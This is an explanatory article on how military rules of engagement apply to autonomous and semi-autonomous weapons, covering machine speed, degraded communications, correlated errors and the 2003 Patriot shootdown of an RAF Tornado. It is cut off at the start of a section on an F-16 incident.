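# Rules of engagement and autonomous weapons: how rules written for people fail at machine speed

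## What are rules of engagement, and how do they reach a weapon?

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent authority that set out when, where, against whom and how armed forces may use force. Governments and commanders issue them for wars, peacekeeping, evacuations and the enforcement of sanctions at sea. The rules let a government direct the use of force from a distance. For example, a defence minister decides in the capital whether a frigate may fire warning shots, and the captain acts on that decision weeks later. Such rules have been written for soldiers, sailors and aircrew, who can look again, ask a superior and notice that the situation has changed. Armed forces now also apply them to weapons that find and attack targets with little human involvement in each shot. Such a weapon can stay within its rules and still use force wrongly, especially when it acts faster than people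 can follow or when its communications fail.

Most ROE for real operations are secret, so public knowledge of them rests on a few texts. In the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (2009), Cole, Drew and colleagues, four officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, compiled model rules that any nation can adapt for exercises or operations. Parts of the US forces' Standing Rules of Engagement, dated June 2005, are secret, but the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for US military lawyers, reprints much of the open portion. An explainer from March 2026, *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do*, still treats the 2005 rules as the basis of US practice.

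### Rules, law and mission orders

The law of armed conflict is the international law that binds all parties in war. ROE may be stricter than that law but never looser. Human Rights Watch, in *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), restated this after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly disparaged such rules. The law permits an attack that will probably kill civilians, so long as the expected loss is not excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Cole and colleagues point out that a commander may be much stricter, and forbid every attack with foreseeable collateral damage or order that a target be disabled rather than destroyed. The reasons are often political. According to the *Operational Law Handbook*, ROE may forbid certain targets or weapons to influence world opinion, or to avoid forcing a potential opponent to respond in self-defence.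 A machine that fully complied with the law of armed conflict could therefore still break its ROE.

A mission order might assign an air-defence battery to protect an airfield, while the ROE specify what it may shoot at as it does so. Cole and colleagues exclude missions, tasks and tactical instructions from ROE. They also note that ROE are guidance in some countries and lawful commands in others.

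The US Standing Rules require a commander deciding how to use force to weigh other factors besides the ROE. These include the assigned mission, the current situation and the higher commander's intent, a short statement of purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when orders no longer fit. The Standing Rules, as reprinted in the *Operational Law Handbook*, describe ROE as a tool that "can never substitute for" commanders' "sound judgment". The ROE are therefore not meant to be a complete procedure for deciding when to fire. A machine given only the ROE lacks much of what a commander is expected to use in making that decision.

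### How drafters build a set of rules

At Bunker Hill in 1775, an American officer supposedly told his men not to shoot until they saw the whites of the enemy's eyes. The textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* treats this order as an early example, though one clearer and shorter than modern rules. Drafters now choose rules from a list of options. In the compendium by Cole and colleagues, each numbered series covers one activity and offers graded options. The series on warning shots, for example, can prohibit them, permit them near specified elements or to compel compliance with specified instructions, or permit them without conditions. The drafter picks an option and fills in any blanks for ranges, weapon types, nationalities or kinds of conduct. Every set of rules must include certain series, among them those on self-defence, warnings and carrying weapons, even if the chosen rule forbids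 the activity. A superior can also "retain" a rule, which then has no effect until that superior activates it for a single case, a period or an area.

The United States has standing rules of engagement that apply everywhere outside its territory, and commanders add supplemental measures for particular missions. Only the President, the Secretary of Defense or the commander of a whole theatre can approve certain measures, which generally permit something otherwise restricted. Lower commanders can add only restrictions, and a commander who tightens rules that the Secretary has approved must notify the Secretary.

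The two systems differ on what a commander may do when no rule covers an action. Under the Sanremo scheme, the commander must assume they have no authority for it beyond self-defence. Under the US Standing Rules, the commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it or reserved its approval. Officers learn their own force's convention in training, but in software somebody has to write the default in. The same list of rules would make a weapon fire under one convention and hold fire under the other.

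Self-defence is largely exempt from this system. US unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and supplemental measures cannot change that. Commanders may, however, limit individual self-defence by members of their unit. Cole and colleagues report that some other countries allow higher authority to limit even the defence of a unit.

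A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against one's own forces or other designated persons or property. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against them. The US definitions also cover force used or threatened to impede the forces' mission. In the text reprinted in the *Operational Law Handbook*, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Personnel at any level may judge whether a threat is imminent, based on all facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time. Two further conditions matter for machines: forces should warn the threatening party and give it a chance to withdraw when time and circumstances permit, and they may use force only while the hostile acts or hostile intent continue.

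US units may also attack people because they belong to a force that the appropriate authority has declared hostile. The units do not need to wait for threatening behaviour, but they may not attack members who are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness.

Hostile intent is the most troublesome of these terms because nobody can observe an intention. Cole and colleagues require both capability and intention, and write that there is "no checklist of indicators that will conclusively determine hostile intent". Depending on the circumstances, they say, indicators may include aiming weapons, adopting an attack profile, closing within weapon release range, or illuminating a ship or aircraft with radar. Much of the evidence about intent comes from how the other party reacts to the defender. Cole and colleagues list steps the defender can take to find out more, such as a radio query,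 a visual signal, a warning shot, or a change of course to see whether the other side keeps up its attack profile.

Commanders nevertheless tie intent to visible signs. In 2026, unnamed US officials told Fox News that commanders in the Persian Gulf could strike Iranian forces first if they saw missile launchers moving or missiles being loaded onto their rails, according to *COUNTDOWN TO CONFLICT* in The Yeshiva World. The account is second-hand and no published order supports it, but it illustrates how a judgment about someone's state of mind can be tied to something a sensor can detect.

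Positive identification means reasonable certainty that the object of an attack is a lawful military target. It is a separate test from hostile intent, which concerns what the object is about to do, so an aircraft can pass one and fail the other. The Sanremo rules let the drafter choose how a target must be identified. One option requires identification by eye, with binoculars or periscopes allowed. A stricter option also requires a stated number or combination of other methods, and a looser one accepts such methods in place of a sighting. These methods include thermal imaging, intercepted signals, the origin and behaviour of a radar track, and "identification friend or foe" (IFF), an electronic query that friendly transponders answer.

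Air-defence units receive one more instruction, the weapons control status, which sets how sure a crew must be before firing. Under "weapons hold", the crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at aircraft identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything not identified as friendly. A change from "tight" to "free" therefore allows the crew to fire at an unidentified aircraft.

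Rules that no longer fit can be revised through a set procedure. In the Sanremo format, the commander on the spot sends a request explaining why the new rule is necessary and what will happen if it is refused. The superior authorises or denies the request, and a third message puts the result into force. In the worked example, a commander enforcing sanctions against one country asks for permission to use force against anyone who uses force to interfere with the mission, and to enter a neighbouring country's territorial sea to disrupt smuggling. The superior grants the first request but refuses the second because the UN Secretary-General has diplomatic action pending, which the commander at sea may not have known.

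Every such message carries a serial number and repeats all the rules in force, so a commander needs to keep only the latest one. For the pocket cards that soldiers carry, the *Operational Law Handbook* recommends printing each revision on card of a new colour and destroying the old ones, or putting an "as of" date on every card. These precautions reduce the risk that someone acts on outdated rules.

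### Four routes from rule to machine

Suppose the battery at the airfield receives a single rule: fire only on aircraft showing hostile intent. This rule can govern the battery's missiles in four ways, which differ in who interprets "hostile intent" and when.

The oldest way of applying ROE to a weapon treats the weapon as a tool, so the rules bind the operator and are not built into the machine. An officer watches an aircraft approach, calls it on the radio, considers what else is flying that day, and decides whether it shows hostile intent. If so, the officer fires, and the missile flies at the target the officer chose. US policy on autonomous weapons takes this approach. People who authorise, direct or operate them must act in accordance with the applicable ROE, as the Lieber Institute notes in *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*. This is sensible for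 a rifle, or for a guided missile that an officer supervises. It becomes doubtful once the machine does part of the judging, because the operator's duty is then a poor guide to what the machine will do. Assumed compliance means treating a system as compliant because its operators are bound by ROE, without testing the system's behaviour against those rules.

On the second route, a crew translates the rule into settings. It chooses a mode (manual or automatic engagement), marks out zones on the map, and enters the criteria the system uses to classify radar tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile. "Hostile intent" might be entered as descending towards the airfield above a certain speed without replying to the IFF query. People still interpret the rule, but they do so hours or days before the aircraft appears, and for a whole class of aircraft at once. If the rules change, the crew can change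 the settings, but someone has to tell them to do so.

Engineers can also write the rule as program logic. The program might then hold a condition of this kind, with invented figures:

*hostile intent = closing on the airfield, and within 40 km, and no IFF reply, and outside every civil air corridor*

When all four parts of the condition are true, the software enters a different permission state, which is the set of actions it may take at that moment without new human input. It could previously track and warn, and now it can launch. The system's designers interpreted the rule perhaps years earlier, without knowing where the battery would be deployed. They had to replace an open-ended assessment of "all facts and circumstances" with facts that the system's sensors and data can supply. This allows an inspector to read and test the condition. A revised rule reaches the weapon only if the engineers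 left a parameter for it or someone installs new software.

The most recent method is to give a language model the ROE as text, along with a description of the aircraft's track, and have it assess whether the aircraft shows hostile intent. Nobody has to define "hostile intent" beforehand, and a new message can be added as soon as it arrives. The model interprets the rule during the engagement, as the officer with the radio does, but its interpretation comes from patterns in its training data, and no line of code specifies what counts as hostile intent. Experiments are needed to determine whether models apply such texts reliably, as they are for rules in code.

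Real systems combine these routes. A battery may use logic written by engineers to classify objects, settings chosen by its crew, and an officer who can stop a launch. The engineers, the crew and the officer have then each given "hostile intent" a different meaning, even though the rule is worded the same in the order, on the screen and in the log.

### Autonomy, speed and silence

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, engages only targets or target groups that a person has selected. The Pentagon makes the same distinction in DoD Directive 3000.09. This distinction cuts across the four routes, since the same battery is semi-autonomous while an officer picks each aircraft and autonomous when the crew switches it to automatic engagement. There is little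 agreement on these terms. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of a shared meaning of "autonomous weapons" a critical gap but argues that the Pentagon's definitions need only an update.

US doctrine is moving towards autonomy, at least on paper. The Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the principles, the Pentagon describes present practice as one "in which a human initiates actions" and foresees systems in which AI initiates them under human monitoring, citing the speed of future warfare as a reason. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

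A system works at machine speed when it senses, decides and acts before a person can review the individual decision. No fixed number of seconds defines this. An airliner at 250 metres per second takes 160 seconds to cover the 40 kilometres in the engineers' condition above, which leaves time for a radio call and a second opinion. A missile at 1,000 metres per second takes 40 seconds. If a dozen missiles arrive together, an officer who reviewed them one after another would have little more than three seconds for each. A battery can therefore go from human speed to machine speed within a day, with no change in its crew or its rule.

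Degraded communications are links that are jammed, delayed, intermittent or lost, so that orders and reports arrive late or not at all. ROE exist partly for this situation. The *Operational Law Handbook* lists as one of their purposes to carry national policy into commanders' actions when they may be unable to reach higher authority. But ROE then depend on a commander at the other end of the link who can tell that a rule has stopped making sense. The request procedure, the retained rule and the numbered message all need a working link.

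### When the rule is obeyed and the shot is wrong

Suppose the battery's crew enters its criteria on Monday, when the airspace is closed to civilian traffic and only an attacker would fly low and fast towards the airfield without answering the IFF query. On Wednesday the authorities reopen a civil air route. The battery's data link is down, so the notice does not reach it. A small passenger aircraft with a broken transponder descends towards the airfield to land. It meets every criterion, and the battery, in automatic mode, shoots it down.

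In this kind of failure, the system obeys the rule even though the circumstances the rule depended on no longer hold. On Wednesday the condition that the system tests was met, but the background facts that had made it a good reason to fire were no longer true. The crew's permission had become a stale authorisation, meaning one that is still in force although the facts that justified it have changed.

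In a malfunction, the equipment departs from its specification, as when a faulty radar reports a descent that never happened or a software error launches a missile although the condition has not been met. Engineers can look for the defect and repair it. Disobedience requires someone who takes a shot knowing the rules forbid it, and armed forces have discipline and courts for that. At the airfield nothing was broken and nobody defied an order, so an investigator who compared the log with Monday's criteria would find every step correct. This kind of failure is harder to distinguish from a malfunction when a system uses a statistical classifier, because a classifier that mistakes one aircraft in a thousand for something else may be performing exactly as its makers promised.

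The rule allowed the battery to fire only on aircraft showing hostile intent, and the passenger aircraft had none, so one could argue that the battery broke the rule. A person who fired in honest and reasonable error would have complied, because Cole and colleagues require a reasonable belief that an attack is imminent, and the US rules require an assessment of the facts known at the time. The argument is stronger against a machine, because the battery held no belief and only detected that its criteria were met. The US wording also leaves unclear whose knowledge counts. Headquarters knew on Wednesday that the route was open, but the battery did not have that information.

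The Sanremo model checklist for planned attacks does provide for changed facts. The commander first answers ten questions on authority, no-strike lists, military advantage, civilian harm, precautions and warnings. The eleventh entry then permits the attack, with an instruction to keep monitoring and a "duty to reassess attack" if circumstances change. An officer can carry out that duty without a list of the changes that would matter. For the battery, somebody would have had to specify in advance that the reopening of an air route was a reason to stop, and give the system a way to receive that information.

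## What do rules written for people take for granted?

Drafters of ROE do not need to tell a soldier to look twice, ask a question when in doubt or stop after a mistake. Most people do these things without an order, but a machine does them only if somebody has programmed it to. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, says that autonomous systems do precisely what people programmed them to do, whether or not that is right at the time. Ordinary ROE depend on at least six assumptions about the people who apply them, and all six can fail at machine speed.

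### Six assumptions

Anyone who writes "fire only on hostile intent" assumes that the soldier has time to look again. At checkpoints, US soldiers use that time to test a driver's intentions. They slow an approaching car with signs, barricades and tyre strips, and if it keeps coming they use loudspeakers, lasers and warning shots. The chapter *Rules of Engagement* in the *Operational Law Handbook* treats the driver's response to each step as evidence of intent. US rules call for a warning only if time permits, so a defender facing a missile seconds away may comply with them and still omit the warning that might have exposed a mistake.

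People also need more time to assess a situation than a simple reaction takes. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), divides an operator's awareness into perceiving what is there, comprehending it and projecting what will happen next. An operator who has not finished perceiving cannot do the other two.

Drafters also assume that a person will interpret open terms such as "hostile intent" on the spot. The handbook recommends training soldiers to do this at a mock checkpoint, where role players approach calmly, grow agitated and may finally start shooting, while the squad works out how much force each stage justifies. Interpretation can make people more careful than their orders require. The lead F-14 pilot in an encounter near Libya took more precautions than the ROE demanded, according to an article the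 U.S. Naval Institute published in May 1989. Software takes extra precautions only if someone programs it to.

The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) criticizes the US rule on hostile intent as too subjective and its definition of "imminent" as too broad. Soldiers also often have to interpret the rule under great pressure. According to Gaston (2017), most international soldiers who fired in conflicts like Afghanistan did so after an ambush or a bomb, or with a suicide bomber speeding towards their checkpoint. But a soldier's interpretation of "hostile intent" applies to one encounter, and the next soldier may interpret it differently, while an interpretation fixed in advance applies to every encounter, and at machine speed nobody reconsiders it between shots. This places a heavy demand on the original wording because, as Schieman (2022)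 argues in *LAWS and the Law*, following abstract rules requires sensitivity to shifts in meaning and to the whole situation.

A soldier who is unsure of a rule can ask a superior if there is time to wait for the answer. In Beirut in 1983, US sentries could not load their weapons without instructions from a commissioned officer. That rule was in force when a suicide bomber drove a truck through the gate of their compound and killed 241 American servicemen, according to the encyclopedia entry *Rules of Engagement*. The attack happened faster than the sentries could have asked for instructions. A system that engages targets every few seconds would normally have too little time to ask. Engineers can program it to request permission, but they must also specify whether it fires or holds fire when no answer arrives within, say, four seconds, and either choice will sometimes be wrong.

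People face the same choice, but they know they are making it. In *Trust in the Machine*, a paper for the US Naval War College, Montgomery (2019) retells the case of H. M. Denny, a lieutenant in Afghanistan in 2008. Just after a roadside bomb hit his platoon, a helicopter crew asked to fire on unidentified men nearby. Denny lacked the authority to approve this and had twelve questions he could not answer in time, but he approved it anyway. The dead men turned out to be insurgents, and Montgomery thinks he was lucky. Even so, Denny knew he was exceeding his authority and could explain himself afterwards, whereas a program that runs out of waiting time and applies its default leaves only a log entry.

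Changes to the rules are supposed to arrive before anyone has to apply them. The handbook warns that ROE may be quite fluid in the first days of an operation, and tells military lawyers to search the message traffic periodically for changes they may have missed. Crews on ships with Aegis, the US Navy's combined radar and missile system, have a similar task. They load their criteria for classifying radar contacts as conditional statements, and Montgomery writes that they should update these when the ship enters another region. An update that comes an hour late does no harm if the ship fires at nothing in that hour. But a system making six engagements a minute would make 360 in that time, possibly all under an outdated authorisation.

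ROE also work best when engagements happen one at a time, and two at once can be difficult even at human speed. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the aircraft as a possible threat. He was fighting Iranian speedboats at the same time, and the Navy's investigator, whom Montgomery quotes, found that this left him very little time to check what his team told him.

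Engaging targets one at a time also gives the defender information. Suppose eight aircraft approach an airfield and the crew fires at the leader. If the other seven turn away, the crew no longer has grounds to fire at them in self-defence. A battery that launches at all eight within a few seconds uses force against those seven before any of them can turn away.

The last assumption is that someone notices a mistake before it is repeated. A sentry who fires at a car and finds a family inside will treat the next car differently, and will probably warn the other sentries. Scharre values a human supervisor for stopping the next failure, not for preventing every one, because the supervisor may learn of a failure only after it has happened. Even trained staff can take a long time to find out what has gone wrong. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre discusses,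 operators took eight minutes to discover that a cooling valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. Foreign Policy (2018) noted that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to halt trading when a price moves too quickly.

### How tempo multiplies errors

Scharre calls the harm that a failing system can do before anyone corrects it its "damage potential". This depends on the hazard of the task, the time between failure and correction, the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition and the weapon's geographic reach. Speed and correction time can be combined with an error rate in a rough formula:

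*wrong engagements before a stop order takes effect = engagement rate × error rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit)*

The figures in this example are invented. An air-defence battery engages the wrong object 5% of the time. Its crew takes 40 seconds to notice a problem and 15 seconds to decide to stop, and the order takes another 10 seconds to reach the launchers, for a total of 65 seconds. At six engagements a minute, the battery completes 6.5 engagements in that time, of which about 0.33 are wrong on average. At one engagement every five minutes, the average is about 0.01. The crew and the software are equally good in both cases, but the faster tempo produces thirty times as many wrong engagements before the order arrives.

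The formula's most serious omission is that errors cluster. An average of 0.33 may be tolerable for a battery under attack, but it doesn't show this clustering. Identical systems make correlated errors because a software flaw in one is likely to be present in all the others. By contrast, Scharre argues, different people in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. He also describes machines failing together. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down. Testers had not found the problem, although the line's location was well known.

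Suppose ten identical batteries make a total of 65 engagements before a stop order takes effect. If each engagement has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the average is 3.25 wrong engagements, and actual results will mostly be close to that. But the 5% might come from a shared flaw that appears in one situation out of twenty and makes every engagement in that situation wrong. The average would still be 3.25, but all 65 engagements would be wrong in that one situation and none would be wrong in the other nineteen. A test programme that never reproduced that situation would record no errors.

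Correlated errors also make a 5% average error rate least informative right after the first mistake, when the crew is deciding whether to stop. One wrong shot is little evidence about the next if errors are independent, but if the batteries share a flaw that has just appeared, the error rate for the next minute may be close to 100%.

The formula leaves out several other things. It counts a wrongly destroyed drone and a wrongly destroyed airliner equally. Missiles already in flight may be impossible to recall, so some damage can follow even a prompt stop order. Ammunition limits how many times the system can fire, and it is the only limit if the link fails and the order never arrives. The error rate may rise if an enemy learns how to deceive the system. The formula also omits the risk of stopping, since a crew that shuts down a battery because of one doubtful engagement may let a real missile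 through.

### Who should have the remaining seconds?

Pentagon policy requires autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Montgomery argues that this policy rests on outdated assumptions about how much time is available. She adds that policymakers have taken for granted that human judgment is superior.

Montgomery opens with a fictional attack on a US destroyer near Fiery Cross Reef, a Chinese outpost in the South China Sea. As is normal in peacetime, the crew has set Aegis to require an operator's permission, and a keyed switch has disabled the missile launchers. When the alarm sends the crew to their stations, less than five seconds remain before missiles flying at three times the speed of sound strike the ship. The ship launches its defensive missiles too late. She wants the Navy to develop enough trust in such systems to use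 their automatic modes in tense confrontations short of war.

The scenario makes a fair case against assuming that time is always available, but it leaves out the hardest part of the problem, identifying the target, because readers already know that the approaching objects are missiles. The captain of the *Vincennes* had to decide what an aircraft was, and Montgomery uses his case as evidence that people can be the weaker part of the system. The Aegis records showed the aircraft climbing steadily and its correct identification signal, while the crew reported a hostile fighter. The investigator concluded that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information.

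This supports greater trust in the sensors, but it does not establish that Aegis in automatic mode would not have fired on the airliner. That would have depended on the conditional statements the crew had loaded. Montgomery's account also gives some support for keeping people involved. The frigate *Sides*, 18 nautical miles away and with a less advanced radar, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain decided that it was no threat. Two automatic systems with the same data and criteria would not have disagreed as the two captains did, and if the criteria were bad, both would have fired.

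Montgomery does not fully resolve the conflict. She accepts that short reaction times are a reason to rely on the machine, while the danger that an accidental shot could start a war is a reason for ROE that keep the decision with a person. Her paper, written for a certificate programme, addresses the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive and argues from known cases without new test data. These limits do not affect the point that a policy cannot give a person time to judge if the attack leaves none.

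Annett and Giordano (2026) worry about the same loss of time but draw a different lesson in *Losing the Loop*, an essay published by the US National Defense University. They write that as systems take on more of the work, the person changes from a decision-maker into a supervisor. The supervisor still has the authority to decide, but the system has already filtered and ranked the information, and the pace leaves little opportunity to question it. People also become less critical of a tool that usually performs well.

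According to the paper, reports of an attack's effects come back through the same data systems that informed the decision to attack, so commanders may infer the outcome without observing it. They can come to measure success by whether the system's outputs agree with one another. The decision loop becomes what the paper calls "self-referential", and errors spread through it. For example, if a system has wrongly classified a bus as a missile launcher, its report may list one destroyed launcher, and a later assessment may treat that entry as confirmation.

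This would lengthen the time to notice in the formula, possibly without limit. A crew might discover its error in a minute if it can see wreckage, but might never discover it if it sees only the system's own report. The essay offers a plausible mechanism but little proof. Annett and Giordano call the cognitive effects measurable but report no measurements, and they leave the remedy to a second part.

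One possible compromise is to guarantee the operator a few seconds before each engagement. ARI considers a minimum of five seconds and acknowledges the main objection, that China or Russia could gain an advantage with systems that do not wait. It replies that US systems already have other delays, which their engagement logic allows for. Five seconds would make little difference for many targets, but in Montgomery's scenario it would use up all the time the ship had left.

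### Have older weapons not done this for decades?

One objection to the claim that machine speed undermines ROE is that the problem should have appeared long ago with sea mines, homing torpedoes and close-in guns. A mine explodes when a passing ship sets it off. A homing torpedo steers itself towards a target after launch. A close-in gun, mounted on a warship, can automatically detect and shoot at an incoming missile in the last seconds before impact. Navies have long used all three under pre-delegated authority, which is permission given in advance to use force later without a new order.

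Autonomy in weapons is older than current debates suggest. The operators of SAGE, an early US air-defence network, at first used its computer picture to order defences into action. Later, the network could send updates to the weapons without a person in between, according to CNAS (2021). The US military went on to deploy weapons that could perform every function of an engagement autonomously.

*AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report by the US research organisation CNA, says that common fears about autonomous weapons often leave out how armed forces use them. A weapon is one part of a larger process for delivering force, in which planners choose where to send it and commanders decide when to switch it on. CNA therefore rated the risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire from the commonly feared problems as low.

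Automatic fire is neither new nor always reckless. But the process surrounding its use protects people only if planners and commanders can foresee what the weapon will meet, or learn of a change in time to act. Whether they can depends largely on the class of targets, the area and duration of the weapon's use, and the presence of civilians.

A close-in gun on a warship at sea violates nearly all of the six assumptions. There is no time to look again or ask anyone, and several missiles may arrive together. These violations matter little because a second look would rarely change the decision. Hardly anything except a weapon flies straight at a warship, low over the water, at the speed of a missile. The gun covers a small area for a few seconds, and civilians are seldom in it. A homing torpedo is similarly limited when a crew fires it at a ship they have already identified, because its run is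 short and the crew has made the important judgment before launch.

Scharre separates some of these features by comparing three weapons that attack radars. He imagines that they all use the same sensor and targeting software, so they differ mainly in how long and how widely they can search and how many targets they can strike. HARM is a missile that a crew launches at a known or likely radar. Harpy is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a radar, then dives into it. The third is a hypothetical drone that can fire several missiles and return to base.

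| Weapon | Targets per flight | Area and duration | What the operator can judge at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | One radar | Narrow field of view, about 4.5 minutes | The surroundings of that radar, including nearby civilians |
| Harpy | One radar | Wide area, more than 2.5 hours | The likely harm from attacking radars in that area generally |
| Hypothetical autonomous drone | Several radars | Potentially thousands of miles, 8 to 24 hours | The same general judgment, for a larger area and a longer period |

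If a HARM's software mistakes a civilian object for a radar, the missile can hit the object only if it happens to pass close by within a few minutes. A Harpy can search for hours, and its operators may be unable to call it back. The autonomous drone could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. Scharre also considers a drone of this kind on patrol before a war has begun. Even if it correctly identified an enemy radar, it might attack when its commander did not want to fight, with disastrous results.

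Harpy doesn't fit neatly into a division between safe old weapons and dangerous new ones. It operates over a wide area for a long time, but it is not a recent invention. It carries a single warhead and attacks only radars, so the damage from one failure is small. Mines support the objection even less, because some of them did cause a crisis. They can remain active for years after the military need has passed, and the states that joined a 1997 treaty have banned anti-personnel mines because of the harm to civilians.

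The older record therefore supports pre-delegated authority within tight limits, but offers much less evidence about systems without such limits. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that autonomous weapons are not new, and argues that the urgent change is the use of modern AI in a wider range of settings than earlier, more bounded systems were used in. ARI is campaigning for Congress to legislate and has a reason to stress novelty, but this distinction does fit the cases above. Even a bounded weapon can end up outside its limits without any change to its software, if its owners move it to a different theatre or use it where many friendly aircraft are flying, as the US Army did with its Patriot batteries in 2003.

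## What happened when Patriot batteries followed their rules in 2003?

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Another battery locked its radar on a US F-16, and the pilot attacked the battery. British and American investigators agreed that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules of engagement. The F/A-18 case is less clear, because investigators found that soldiers had violated a procedure.

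### How Patriot came to fire automatically

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers watch the screens. The software classifies each radar track and displays a symbol for it. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He adds that Patriot operates much lower, in cluttered airspace where classification mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

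Ballistic missiles changed that practice because they arrive too fast for an operator to manage each step of an engagement. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Their batteries were under "weapons hold", the strictest control status, and fired on no allied aircraft, according to UPI (2003). Hawley says the Army came home overconfident. He warned in an unpublished 1992 paper against relying on automatic mode, but the warning had no effect.

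The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, points out that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Phil Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked UPI why Patriots were targeting aircraft at all, since no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war. But when the crews applied their rules, their screens showed the planes as missiles. A ban on shooting at aircraft would not have saved either plane unless the system also got better at telling aircraft from missiles.

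### The Tornado, 23 March

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at almost 18,000 feet at 02:48 local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London). The pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams, died instantly. The fullest official account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The Board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and US witnesses.

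The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. The software identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. These criteria were very broad because they allowed for the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado, which had just begun its descent towards the base, fit the flight profile and did not answer the system's IFF query. The screen then showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery.

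The self-defence rule allowed the crew to engage such a missile. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. US Central Command, which ran the war, also concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and ROE. It found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The rule was sensible if the object was a missile, but the crew had little evidence of that beyond the software's classification. The RAF Board found the ROE "not robust enough" to stop a crew from engaging a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

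The crew also lacked information that might have made it doubt the symbol. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The RAF Board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own. The Board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if it had seen the wider air picture.

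IFF failed on both the battery and the aircraft. It had an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, possibly because its poor communications links made them hard to obtain. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before engine start, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. The airmen had a procedure for flying without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew theirs had failed.

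The Ministry of Defence summary names the missile hit as the immediate cause and lists eight contributory factors:

| Contributory factor | Area | What the RAF Board found |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot's classification criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Software | They should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat |
| Patriot's ROE for anti-radiation missiles | Rules | They did not protect a misclassified friendly aircraft |
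| Firing doctrine and crew training | Crew | Training had focused on generic threats, not Iraqi ones or false alarms |
| Autonomous battery operation | Communications | The crew could not see the widest available air picture |
| Patriot IFF procedures | Identification | The battery had no Mode 1 codes |
| Serviceability of the Tornado's IFF | Identification | It had a fault that the airmen did not know about |
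| Aircraft routing and airspace control measures | Airspace control | Planners had not allowed for the batteries' positions and likely arcs of fire |
| Orders and instructions | Airspace control | Guidance on flying without IFF was misleading |

Central Command officials blamed the Tornado's transponder for the misidentification, but the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause. Repairing the transponder would be enough only if it were the sole cause. Five of the eight factors concern the Patriot battery, and another aircraft with a broken transponder would have faced the same criteria and the same rule.

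In this case, the criteria for firing were too broad from the start, so they could lead to a wrong shot even if nothing had changed since they were written. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

### The F-16, 24 March

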